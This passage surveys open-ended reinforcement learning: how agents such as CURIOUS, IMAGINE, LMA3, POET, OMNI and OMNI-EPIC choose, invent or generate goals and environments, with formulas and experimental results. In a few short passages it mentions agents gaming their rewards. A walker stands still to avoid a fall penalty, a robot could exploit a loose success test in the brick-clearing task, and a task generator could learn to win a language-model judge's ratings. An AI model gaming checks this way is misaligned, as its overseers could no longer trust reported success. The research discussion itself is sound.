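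In one run, the arm's success at Pick and Place fell after about 80,000 episodes, and the rule then selected it more often. The team could not trigger forgetting on demand, so they tested this response by simulating a sensor failure. After 237,500 episodes, the arm began to see cube 2 shifted by 0.05 units, a distance equal to the tolerance for success. Pushing cube 2 was one of the four modules in this experiment, so average success dropped by about a quarter. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, 45% fewer than the 78,000 taken by an arm that chose modules at random. Each figure comes from ten runs.

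Another experiment added four or seven distracting modules, in which the goal was to push a cube that was out of reach and moved at random. With seven, an agent that chooses modules at random spends 7/11, or 64%, of its practice on goals it can never achieve. If CURIOUS measures no progress on them, it spends only their minimum share, 0.4 × 7/11, or about 25%. As expected, CURIOUS's lead over random choice grew with the number of distractors.

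In the team's quick tests, the method worked with at least ten achievable modules, but they expected it to fail with many more. They also noted that a moving average reacts slowly, so the arm keeps practising a module for a while after mastering it and is late to detect one that has just become learnable.

### Progress or intermediate difficulty

Many other systems choose goals of intermediate difficulty, like the three-block arm, which chose the candidate goal with a success rate closest to 50%. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) reviews several. GoalGAN, for example, trains a network to propose goals that the agent reaches only some of the time. Another method trains several networks to estimate how well the agent will do and looks for goals where their estimates differ, since the estimates tend to be similar for very easy or very hard goals.

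A rule that prefers a 50% success rate and a rule that prefers progress both avoid goals that the agent always or never reaches. They differ on goals where the success rate stays in the middle. Suppose the arm can toss a coin, and one of its goals is to make it land heads. It will succeed half the time however long it practises, so the first rule will rate this goal as ideal and keep choosing it, much as a curious agent keeps watching static. If the arm's success rate at stacking has meanwhile risen from 10% to 30%, the progress rule gives stacking a score of 0.20 and the coin a score near zero.

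Chance still affects the progress rule because the agent estimates its success rates from a limited number of tests. Two estimates of a true 50% rate differ by chance by about 3 percentage points on average with 300 self-tests in each window, and by about 10 points with 30 tests, which is as large as many real gains. In the experiments of Forestier and colleagues, the agent measured no progress on static objects but a little on the wandering cat and dog.

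A difficulty rule needs only one estimate of the success rate, so it can work with fewer tests and react sooner. It also catches some forgetting, since a skill that falls from 95% to 60% moves back into the preferred range. But if the skill falls to zero, the rule can't distinguish it from an impossible goal.

The case for choosing goals by progress rests more on this reasoning than on direct comparison, because Colas and colleagues compared their selection rule with random choice and not with a rule based on difficulty. The survey of autotelic agents by Colas and colleagues recommends testing such agents on interactions with random outcomes, among other conditions, because those outcomes allow no learning progress.

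### A language model that predicts its own progress

Keeping a separate record for each goal is feasible with four modules but not with thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Little-Zoo, a text-only simulated world. An agent reads an instruction and a list of objects, then writes actions such as "go to water". To grow a lion, it has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. If the scene contains no water, this goal is impossible.

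The agent trained on 25,000 goals, each a combination of an instruction and a scene. About 80% of the goals were impossible, and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. Filling one window of 300 self-tests for every goal would take 7.5 million episodes, but the whole training run had 500,000.

The agent is a small language model of 248 million parameters. A second copy, with its own trainable additions, reads a goal and estimates the probability that the agent will reach it. It trains on the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. The program also keeps the estimator's last 100 versions, so it can compare the newest version, $C_t$, with the oldest, $C_{t-N}$:

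$$\widehat{LP}(g) = \left|\,C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)\,\right|$$

The rest of the rule is almost the same as in CURIOUS, with the share of goals chosen at random falling from 100% to 20% during training. Unlike in CURIOUS, a result on one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar wording. If the agent starts to succeed at growing one kind of plant, predicted progress rises for other plants, including ones it has never tried to grow.

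This was the only method without expert help to reach at least 90% success in every category, averaged over eight runs. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal did not master carnivores. On goals the agent had not trained on, this method's estimated success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate records. The error was larger for carnivores, at 0.30, and the estimator wrongly rated some of those goals as impossible.

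One competitor, which tracked progress over five groups that the researchers had defined, learned faster. One group held all the impossible goals, so the agent could dismiss them together. Gaven and colleagues also made the task somewhat easier, because random exploration of the full set of about 20 million combinations, 92% of which are impossible, was too slow to find the learnable goals with the computing time available. They advise against extending their findings to real-world settings because they used only small models and a controlled environment.

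### Difficulty after practice

Pappalardo returned to intermediate difficulty in 2026 but measured it differently. His system, ULEE, trains an agent in small grid worlds with several rooms, before anyone has given it a task. The agent does not receive a description of its goal. It plays a series of $H$ episodes in the same world, remembers what it did and when it was rewarded, and has to work out what the goal is. The difficulty of a goal $g$ is the agent's failure rate over the last $K$ episodes, once it has had time to adapt:

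$$d(g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=H-K+1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\{\text{goal reached in episode } j\}\right]$$

A goal that the agent always misses at first but usually reaches by the end therefore counts as fairly easy. A score based on first attempts would put it among the impossible goals.

Another policy explores each world first and earns reward for finding situations that the main agent would struggle to reproduce. A third network estimates the difficulty of each candidate goal, because measuring it directly would take a full series of episodes. The system then picks a goal at random from those with an estimated difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Absolute Zero, in which a language model sets itself problems, also relies on how often the solver succeeds.

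After this training, the agent reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals within 20 episodes as an agent that acted at random. It also did better than an agent trained with DIAYN, an older method that rewards an agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart. Scoring difficulty after adaptation helped more as the test worlds became harder. But in two of the three sets of worlds, the agent earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

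ULEE does not use learning progress in the sense that CURIOUS does, and Pappalardo did not compare the two. Allowing time for adaptation would not solve the coin problem either, because a goal that depends on a coin toss would still have a difficulty of 0.5 after any amount of practice, well within the range from which ULEE draws goals.

### What the engineers wrote

CURIOUS chooses which module to practise but very little else. Engineers wrote the modules, the tests for success and the regions from which the arm draws its targets. The arm could switch from practising pushing to practising stacking, but it could not invent goals such as building a tower of three cubes or lining the cubes up by size. Colas and colleagues regarded the hand-written modules as a temporary support and expected later agents to construct their own. The later systems IMAGINE and LMA3 use language to propose goals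 outside a fixed list.

The newer selection methods still depend on human choices. In Little-Zoo, researchers supplied the instructions and the function that checks them. ULEE finds its own candidate goals, but a person chose which features of a situation define a goal. Pappalardo tried two definitions. One required the agent to reproduce the number of each kind of object in the grid, and the other required it to reproduce the exact layout and its own position. On a later test that involved unlocking a door, the agent trained on object counts averaged 0.75, while the agent trained on exact layouts averaged 0.02, no better than acting at random.

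## IMAGINE and LMA3, agents that invent goals in language

CURIOUS could only practise goals from regions its engineers had defined, and agents that learn their goal space from experience stay close to what they have already seen. A model trained only on a robot arm's images of blocks lying flat on a table will produce pictures of blocks lying flat in slightly different places, and is very unlikely to produce a tower. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built an agent called IMAGINE to get past this limit.

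*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes another drawback of using images as goals. An agent that tries to match a picture of a garden also has to match the colour of the sky, which it can't control. The sentence "go to the garden" doesn't mention the sky. Sentences are also easy to recombine into new goals, but many of these goals are impossible in the agent's world.

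### IMAGINE and its social partner

IMAGINE controls a hand in a simulated 2D world called Playground. Each scene has three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, plus food and water. The hand can move, grasp things and let go of them. Animals grow if the hand brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. A simple grammar with the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" describes 256 achievable goals.

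The agent starts with no goals and no trained reward function. It learns its goals and its reward function from a *social partner*, a program that stands in for a parent. After each episode the partner describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door", but it never gives instructions or rewards. The agent drops "you" and keeps "grasp red door" as a goal it can choose later.

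From these descriptions, the agent trains a classifier to recognise success. It pairs the final scene with each of the partner's sentences as examples of success, and with every other goal it knows as examples of failure. This works because the partner, by default, mentions every sentence in its repertoire that is true of the scene. For a scene $s$ and a goal $g$, the classifier gives each object $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1:

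$$R(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i(s,g) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one object } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same network scores every object, so what it learns about growth from a pig can carry over to a rose.

To invent a goal, the agent looks for known sentences that differ by one word. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" it infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Once imagination is switched on, half the goals the agent samples are invented sentences.

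### A tree that grows and a lamp that doesn't

The partner never describes a plant growing, so the agent has no description of "grow green tree" to learn from. When the agent chooses this goal, the partner sets out a scene with a green tree and some water. This helps the agent considerably, because the partner's program already includes the fact that trees need water.

In tests before it began to imagine goals, the agent treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often. Its classifier had learned from animals what growth looks like, and it gave a reward only when the plant grew, which required water. As the agent practised its invented goals, this reward led it to bring plants water more often.

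The same word swap produces "grow red lamp". The partner supplies a red lamp, the agent carries water to it, and the lamp stays the same size. A correct classifier gives no reward, but the goal stays on the list, and the agent will eventually draw it again. CURIOUS would give such a goal little practice because its success rate never changes. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest adding selection by learning progress to IMAGINE.

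Once the agent has heard all the partner's sentences, it can produce 136 more by swapping words, of which 56 are achievable. Most of the others are about growing furniture, food or water. A few make no sense, such as "grasp red blue thing".

The team counted the trips to the lamp as exploration because a person watching would see a purpose in them. They compared this behaviour to a child trying to feed a doll. By their count, imagination increased both these interactions and the achievable ones that the partner never describes. The increase for furniture is almost automatic, since an agent that sets itself the goal of growing lamps will carry water to them.

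Success rates are better evidence that imagination helps. The team held back 64 achievable goals that the partner never described and tested the agent on them, with two designs for the policy network:

| Policy network | With imagination | Without imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each object separately | 76% | 51% |
| Processes the whole scene at once | 15% | 17% |

Imagination helped only the network that could transfer skills between objects. The quality of the invented goals also mattered. When the team added random strings of words, doubling the number of invented sentences outside the held-back set, the agent no longer did significantly better than one without imagination. An agent that invented only half as many goals still improved, including on similar goals it had not invented.

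The partner does not have to be present throughout training. An agent with imagination whose partner described only the first 10% of episodes still did better on the held-back goals than an agent without imagination whose partner was always present. But the agent can invent goals only from words the partner has used. It could not invent eight of the held-back goals because they contained the word "flower", which the partner never used.

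### LMA3 puts a language model in the partner's place

In LMA3, Colas and colleagues replaced the partner and the word swaps with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The agent acts in a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It has 25 steps per episode, and at each step it chooses from about 30 to 50 commands, such as slicing a potato.

1. **Propose.** The language model reads a transcript of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It writes a new goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from the list. One such goal was to serve a roasted sliced potato with a fried diced apple.
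2. **Act.** The agent replays the commands it has stored for each subgoal. It sometimes cuts the last sequence short, then spends the remaining steps on random commands, favouring those it has rarely used.
3. **Describe.** The model reads the new transcript and lists up to ten things that the agent achieved, with the step at which each happened. This is hindsight relabelling in words.
4. **Judge.** Given a separate prompt, the model decides whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, the subgoals and each item on the list from step 3.
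5. **Store.** For each confirmed description, the agent saves the shortest sequence of commands that has achieved it.

For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent skips the proposals. After a random first episode, it draws its goals from earlier descriptions.

The agent's policy is therefore a dictionary of command sequences, with no network to train. This works because every episode starts with the same kitchen. If the knife started somewhere else, the stored sequences for slicing would fail. The team accepted this limitation because they wanted to study the goals, and because calls to the language model already cost about $240 for a run of 10,000 episodes.

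In one run, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, each with a command sequence that had supposedly achieved it. This number needs some discounting. "Grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two goals, and the model's judgements were wrong about 9% of the time for both successes and failures in a check of 100 attempts. To get a better sense of variety, the team grouped the goals by their first verb and borrowed a measure of species diversity from ecology. If $p_v$ is the share of goals that begin with verb $v$, the effective number of verbs is

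$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v\Big)$$

$D$ is 2 when half the goals begin with "cut" and half with "cook", and it falls to about 1.4 when nine in ten begin with "cut".

The team also wrote a list of 69 goals, such as "slice the red apple" and "open the fridge", and did not show it to LMA3. They compared the full system with versions that lacked some parts. The "tips" in this table are human-written examples of more abstract ways to describe an attempt.

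| Version | Success on the 69 goals | Diversity of the agent's own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% | Highest |
| No tips | 99% | Lower |
| No tips, no proposed goals | 98% | Slightly lower still |
| No tips, no step-by-step reasoning in the prompts | 96% | Much lower |
| Ordinary agent trained on the 69 goals | 100% | Limited to the 69 goals |

After training, the team ran a hand-coded checker over each agent's stored sequences to get these success rates. The rates show that LMA3 had done nearly everything on the list at some point, although the language model had sometimes described the attempt as something else.

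Asking the model to propose goals added surprisingly little variety. Most of the variety came from the model's descriptions of what the agent had already done, which included "waste food" and placing an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. Nearly all the proposals were recipes with different ingredients or themes, such as a colourful meal. The team attributes this to the kitchen, which offers little to do besides cooking.

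### The language model's idea of a worthwhile goal

A language model can suggest far more goals than IMAGINE's word swaps can, but its suggestions also reflect a view of which goals are worth pursuing. Colas and colleagues want this influence, arguing that an agent learning in isolation has no reason to arrive at goals that people care about. They use the language model as a rough stand-in for human culture and prompt it for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" things the agent did.

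Small changes to such a prompt can have large effects. The tips in LMA3 were only 11 example descriptions, such as "use the oven for the second time", which replaced simple ones such as "roast a white onion". The agent's goals became more varied for the rest of training, and more of them combined several actions. Whoever writes the examples therefore influences thousands of the agent's goals, even though LMA3 has no hand-written list of goals.

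Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tested how much a language model's common sense helps. Their method, ELLM, gives the model a description of the agent's surroundings at every step and asks what to do next. Another program describes what the agent then does. An encoder $E$ turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is the similarity between the description $c$ and the closest suggestion $g_i$:

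$$r = \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big)$$

The agent gets no reward if this value is below a threshold, and the program removes suggestions that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. The agent doesn't choose among the suggestions, since reaching any of them earns a reward. In tests, agents that could not see the suggestions explored about as well as those that could. ELLM therefore works much like a curiosity bonus restricted to sensible actions.

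In Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft, ELLM unlocked about six achievements per episode. Methods that reward novelty alone, including random network distillation, unlocked fewer than three, while an agent rewarded for the true list of sensible goals unlocked about nine. The team had added useless commands such as "eat zombie", which makes common sense more of an advantage. About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable at the time.

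But the model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, an important tool in the game. An agent that relies on them gets no reward for making one and may never learn to do it. Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty bonus to cover such gaps.

In another of their tests, a simulated robot tidies a room. The correct place for each object came from a survey of people, which is not a neutral standard. The language model identified between 50% and 88% of the correct places, depending on the room. Some of its supposed errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. A robot trained on the model's suggestions would learn to tidy a room according to them, which might not match its owner's preferences.

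*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) directly compares the goals that people and language models choose, and reports that they differ. This is a reason for caution about using a language model as a substitute for human interests.

### Goals written as code

In LMA3, the language model writes a goal as a sentence and later judges whether the agent achieved it. Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) combined the two steps in *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*. Their language model writes each goal as the code of a reward function. For "cook two red ingredients", the function could return 1 if at least two ingredients are both red and cooked. It gives the same answer every time, without another call to the model. But it can only test what the simulator records, and if the model translates the goal into code incorrectly,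 the reward will be consistently wrong.

The model uses estimates of difficulty and learnability when it writes goals. The agent then chooses among these goals by learning progress, as CURIOUS did with its hand-written modules. In preliminary experiments, the agent could learn a larger share of these goals than of those from an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, which also writes its environments as code.

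Two papers from 2025 address problems that arise as such systems grow. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* aims to reduce the very frequent language model calls that methods like ELLM make. The model writes a reusable function that generates goals, then adjusts only the function's parameters. *HERAKLES* addresses goals that become more complex as an agent learns. A language model chooses which skills to use, a second policy learns to carry them out, and both keep learning as the set of skills changes.

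### The games people invent

People set themselves much stranger goals than these agents do. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of one supermarket car park. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied such goals by asking people to invent single-player games with scoring systems in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys.

The team collected 98 games and translated them by hand into a small programming language. The program for a simple throwing game checks that the player holds a ball, which then flies through the air and lands in the bin. It awards points for each completed throw. Because the program tests a sequence of events, it can express conditions that a single target state can't, such as throwing without stepping off the rug.

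People reused a few ideas heavily. Five of the 126 structures the team identified in the programs made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 structures appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a generator to invent new games. It describes each program $g$ by 89 features $\phi(g)$, such as its length and whether its parts refer to the same objects, and computes a score:

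$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

Training sets the weights $\theta$ so that the human games score higher than randomly damaged copies. The generator makes random changes to programs and sorts the results into categories by their main elements, such as throwing or stacking. It keeps the highest-scoring program in each category so that no single kind of game crowds out the rest.

A hundred other people rated a selection of the games without knowing where they came from. When a generated game fell into the same category as a human game, the ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Raters scored generated games in categories without a human example about 1.4 points lower than the human games for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and about one point lower for fun. Some of these games combined parts that made sense separately but had little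 to do with each other, such as throwing a golf ball and arranging blocks.

Raters judged games with higher scores from the generator to be more fun and more human-like, but less creative. The team thinks the score favours typical games. A goal generator trained to imitate people may therefore be weakest at producing the unusual goals that make human play interesting.

The researchers tested how people judge the games but did not train an agent to play them. They hope such richer goals will help artificial agents explore, and they suggest adding learning progress or novelty to the generator's score. They left out games that required too much subjective interpretation, and they don't yet know how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program.

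## POET and OMNI-EPIC, systems that invent the world as well as the task

LMA3's language model proposed mostly recipes because its kitchen offered little else. An agent in any fixed world eventually runs out of new skills to learn, as the arm with three blocks on its table does. Training against an opponent that also improves helps for a while, since the opponent's moves keep changing. But Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that the game itself stays the same, and that a system will never learn to write poetry by practicing Go. Their algorithm, POET, therefore changes the world while agents learn to cope with it.

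### How POET grows obstacle courses

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on 2D obstacle courses. A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of gap widths and stump heights, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

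The system starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats four operations.

1. **Mutate.** Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET may copy that course and change some of its numbers by a small step. Gaps are at most 0.8 units wide when they first appear, and the limit moves by 0.4 at a time, so it takes at least 13 more mutations to get gaps of 6 units.
2. **Filter.** POET tries a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones. In the main experiment it kept 20 courses active and removed the oldest to make room.
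3. **Optimise.** Each walker trains on its own course. The learning algorithm tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the copies that did well.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The filter is a version of the preference for intermediate difficulty. An earlier system, which evolved mazes, kept a maze only if one of its current agents could already solve it, so it discarded mazes that an agent could have learned with a little practice. POET admits courses that no walker has solved yet, because its lower limit of 50 is far below the 230 needed for a solution.

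### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same learning algorithm, making five attempts per course. The best score on any course was 39.6. On a course with wide gaps, one walker lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and stood there until time ran out. A walker loses almost no points by standing still but loses 100 for a failed jump, so small changes towards jumping lowered this walker's score.

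In a tougher comparison, the walker trained on a curriculum with the same computing budget as POET. It began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the obstacles grew a step closer to those of the target course. This often worked for the mildest targets but failed on the harder ones, which combined at least two of three features: very wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground.

The difference seems to come largely from transfer. In one run, a walker learned to shuffle across flat ground on bent knees, which was good enough there. POET then made a copy of the course with small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, it went on to score 349, while the original shuffler, left to practise alone for as long, reached 309. A person designing a curriculum for flat ground would be unlikely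 to add stumps. With transfer switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the test courses were ones it happened to have solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Each main run also took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a successor, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

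The walkers' objective is always to reach the end of the course, and the surrounding program selects which course comes next. As with Agent57, POET sets its own goals only if that program counts as part of the agent. Its worlds are also limited to features that engineers specified, so it can widen a gap but can't add a door or a ball.

### Endless progress on trivial tasks

In a larger space of worlds, an agent can also get stuck on tasks that are learnable, unlike television static, but not worth the time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that rearranges silverware in slightly new configurations forever. Learning progress, the rule that CURIOUS uses, does not prevent this. Each arrangement is a little different and the agent gets better at it with practice, so the rule keeps selecting more of them.

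OMNI asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. If $w_i$ is the weight that task $i$ gets from learning progress, the probability of practising it is

$$p_i = \frac{m_i w_i}{\sum_j m_j w_j}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model calls the task interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if it calls the task boring} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent in the game Crafter is progressing equally fast on ten tasks. One is making a stone pickaxe, and the other nine are collecting 2, 3, and so on up to 10 pieces of wood. If learning progress alone determines what the agent practices, the wood tasks take up 90% of its practice. If the model classifies those nine tasks as boring, their share falls to 0.009/1.009, or about 0.9%.

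Zhang and colleagues built their Crafter test around this situation. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where an agent follows written instructions, and in a realistic 3D kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or more than 60% of the time in the kitchen.

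| World | Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI learned more tasks overall even though it gave the repeats almost no practice. In the kitchen, the language model GPT-4 invented the tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the conditions for success. This result is harder to interpret because the two rival methods drew their tasks at random, and most of these were too difficult. OMNI's lead may therefore come as much from easier tasks as from more interesting ones.

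### OMNI-EPIC writes the world in code

In the kitchen, OMNI could invent tasks but not rooms or objects. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this restriction by having a language model program each environment. The agent, a wheeled robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, can move forwards and backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. The system starts from three task descriptions written by people.

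1. **Look up related tasks.** The program picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks the robot failed to learn.
2. **Describe a new task.** A language model reads these and proposes something new that the robot should be able to learn. After the robot had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both.
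3. **Write the environment.** A language model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets out the objects, moves them, computes the reward and decides when an attempt ends. A separate function tests for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. **Check for interest.** A language model compares the task with its closest neighbours in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the program discards it.
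5. **Train.** The robot starts from the policy it learned on the most similar task it has solved, then practises by reinforcement learning.
6. **Store the result.** A solved task goes into the archive. After a failure, the model revises the environment, for example by simplifying it, and the robot tries again. If it still fails after a set number of revisions, the task enters the archive as a failure.

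Failed tasks help the model propose easier ones. When the robot could not learn to push a box across a moving platform, the model left the pushing out of later platform tasks. It also proposed a field with fewer obstacles after the robot could not get through an earlier one.

The reward helps the robot learn, and the success test determines whether it has completed the task. For "run forward", the reward might be higher when the robot runs fast and moves its legs in a natural rhythm, while the test only checks whether it has passed a certain point. Because the robot never trains on the test, it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

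But the test can still accept less than the description requires. One generated task tells the robot to clear a building site by carrying bricks, scrap metal and planks to the right bins one piece at a time. Its code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece touches the bin. The code doesn't enforce the one-piece limit, so a robot that pushed several bricks against the brick bin would get credit for every brick it had touched.

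### Measuring variety and progress

To test how varied the tasks were, Faldor and colleagues had the system generate 200 of them without training a robot, assuming that the robot would solve each one. The tasks ranged from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, and nobody had to define a new kind of obstacle for any of them. The team measured variety by turning each task's description and code into a point on a 2D map, dividing the map into cells and counting the cells that contained a task. The full system filled more cells than either a version without the archive or one without the instructions and checks about interestingness.

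That comparison used three runs of each version. Even if every run of the full system beat every run of another version, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20. The measure also counts tasks that the robot might never complete, such as a search-and-rescue mission in a two-storey building.

A second measure, which includes training, counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. Over five runs, the count kept rising for as long as the team could continue them, and it rose faster than in the other two versions. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, and here the observer is a language model. A system therefore scores well by satisfying much the same kind of judge that already filters its tasks.

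In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the check for interest rejected one. Each solved task had its own specialist policy, which the team did not test on other tasks.

Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people for ratings, which agreed with the coded success tests 72.7% of the time. This agreement is evidence about whether the robot had completed the described task, not whether people found the tasks interesting.

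### A model's taste and people's

Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model has absorbed human ideas of what is interesting because people constantly write about what interests or bores them. Their experiments support a narrower claim. In Crafter, the researchers decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were repeats. In two further tests, the boring tasks were combinations of the interesting ones ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or rewordings of them ("gather wood"). OMNI did almost as well as a version with an ideal judge the researchers had built.

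So the model can identify redundant tasks, which is useful when an agent might otherwise keep collecting wood. Identifying tasks that are new but pointless is harder, and the Crafter tests did not include any. A match with the researchers' labels also does not show that other people would agree, and the 2026 comparison of people's and language models' goals gives some reason to doubt that they would.

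Zhang and colleagues expect trouble if a generator is optimised hard to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, because the generator might learn to get high ratings for tasks that don't interest people. The researchers propose collecting fresh human ratings during training and using them to update the model.

### Generated worlds for language-model agents

Researchers now generate environments for training language models as well as robots. These environments may be websites, software tools or games. A fixed set of training examples doesn't get harder as a model improves, so the model soon has little left to learn from it. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish environments written as code, like those of OMNI-EPIC, from those in which a neural network predicts how the world would respond to each action.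 Code gives more reliable feedback, but a neural network can generate situations that nobody programmed.

Some of these systems make tasks harder as the agent improves, much as POET does, and others add new kinds of scenario. Absolute Zero also trains the task setter. The survey finds that methods for checking whether generated environments work correctly are well established, but that researchers have done much less to measure their variety, complexity and realism. A developer can therefore generate thousands of working environments without a good way to tell how many teach anything different.

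One recent alternative to asking what is interesting is to ask what a task would help the agent learn next. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, tried this on a fixed list of 256 goals in Craftax, a game similar to Crafter. Before training, a language model estimates how much learning one task would help with another, as a number $C$ between 0 and 1. The program links these estimates into chains and computes the potential of a task $m$:

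$$D(m) = \sum_{t \neq m} w(t)\, \max_{p:\, m \to t} \Big[\kappa^{|p|} \prod_{(s,u) \in p} C(s,u)\Big]$$

Here $w(t)$ is the importance of a later, unsolved task $t$, $p$ is a chain of tasks leading to it, and $\kappa$ discounts longer chains. Suppose collecting wood helps with building a table ($C = 0.9$), which helps with making a pickaxe ($C = 0.8$), and $\kappa = 0.9$. If both later tasks have an importance of 1, the table adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the potential of collecting wood, and the pickaxe adds 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. The program then favours tasks that have both high potential and current learning progress. It uses a separate estimate for tasks on which the agent has not yet succeeded, because past progress gives no guidance there.

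When the aim was to learn a single goal, the method made substantial progress on some goals where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned skills. The model's estimates are predictions that training can prove wrong, unlike judgments about what is interesting. However, this version consults the model only before training and does not correct the estimates afterwards.

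## Absolute Zero and self-play between a task setter and a solver

POET changes its obstacle courses at random, and OMNI-EPIC prompts a language model whose parameters stay fixed, so neither system trains the part that generates tasks. Other researchers train it through a game between a task setter and a solver, in which the setter's reward depends on how well the solver performs. If the setter gets more reward when the solver fails, it can increase its reward by setting impossible tasks.

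### Setting a task by doing it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, prevented this shortcut by making the setter perform each task first. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. In a maze with a light switch and a second switch that opens a door, for example, Alice, the setter, might open the door, turn off the light and stop. The maze then returns to its starting state, and Bob, the solver, has to produce the same final state.

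The setter has just reached the goal through a sequence of actions. The solver has the same body and starting point, so the same actions will work again, provided the world responds to them in the same way. IMAGINE could set itself the goal of growing a lamp because it only had to write a sentence, whereas the setter in this game would have to grow a lamp before it could propose that goal.

When the environment can't be reset, the solver starts where the setter stopped and has to restore the original state. This version works only if actions can be undone, at least approximately. The solver couldn't, for example, repair a vase that the setter had broken by pushing it off a table.

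If $t_A$ is the number of steps the setter takes and $t_B$ the number the solver takes, the rewards are

$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\ t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If the solver fails, $t_B$ is set to all the time left after the setter's turn. Take an episode of 80 steps with $\gamma = 1$. If the setter needs 10 steps and the solver 12, the setter earns 2. If the solver fails the same task, $t_B$ is 70 and the setter earns 60. But if the setter spends 30 steps on a task that the solver fails, it earns only 50 − 30 = 20. The best strategy is therefore to find the quickest task that the solver can't yet do, which tends to be just beyond its current ability.

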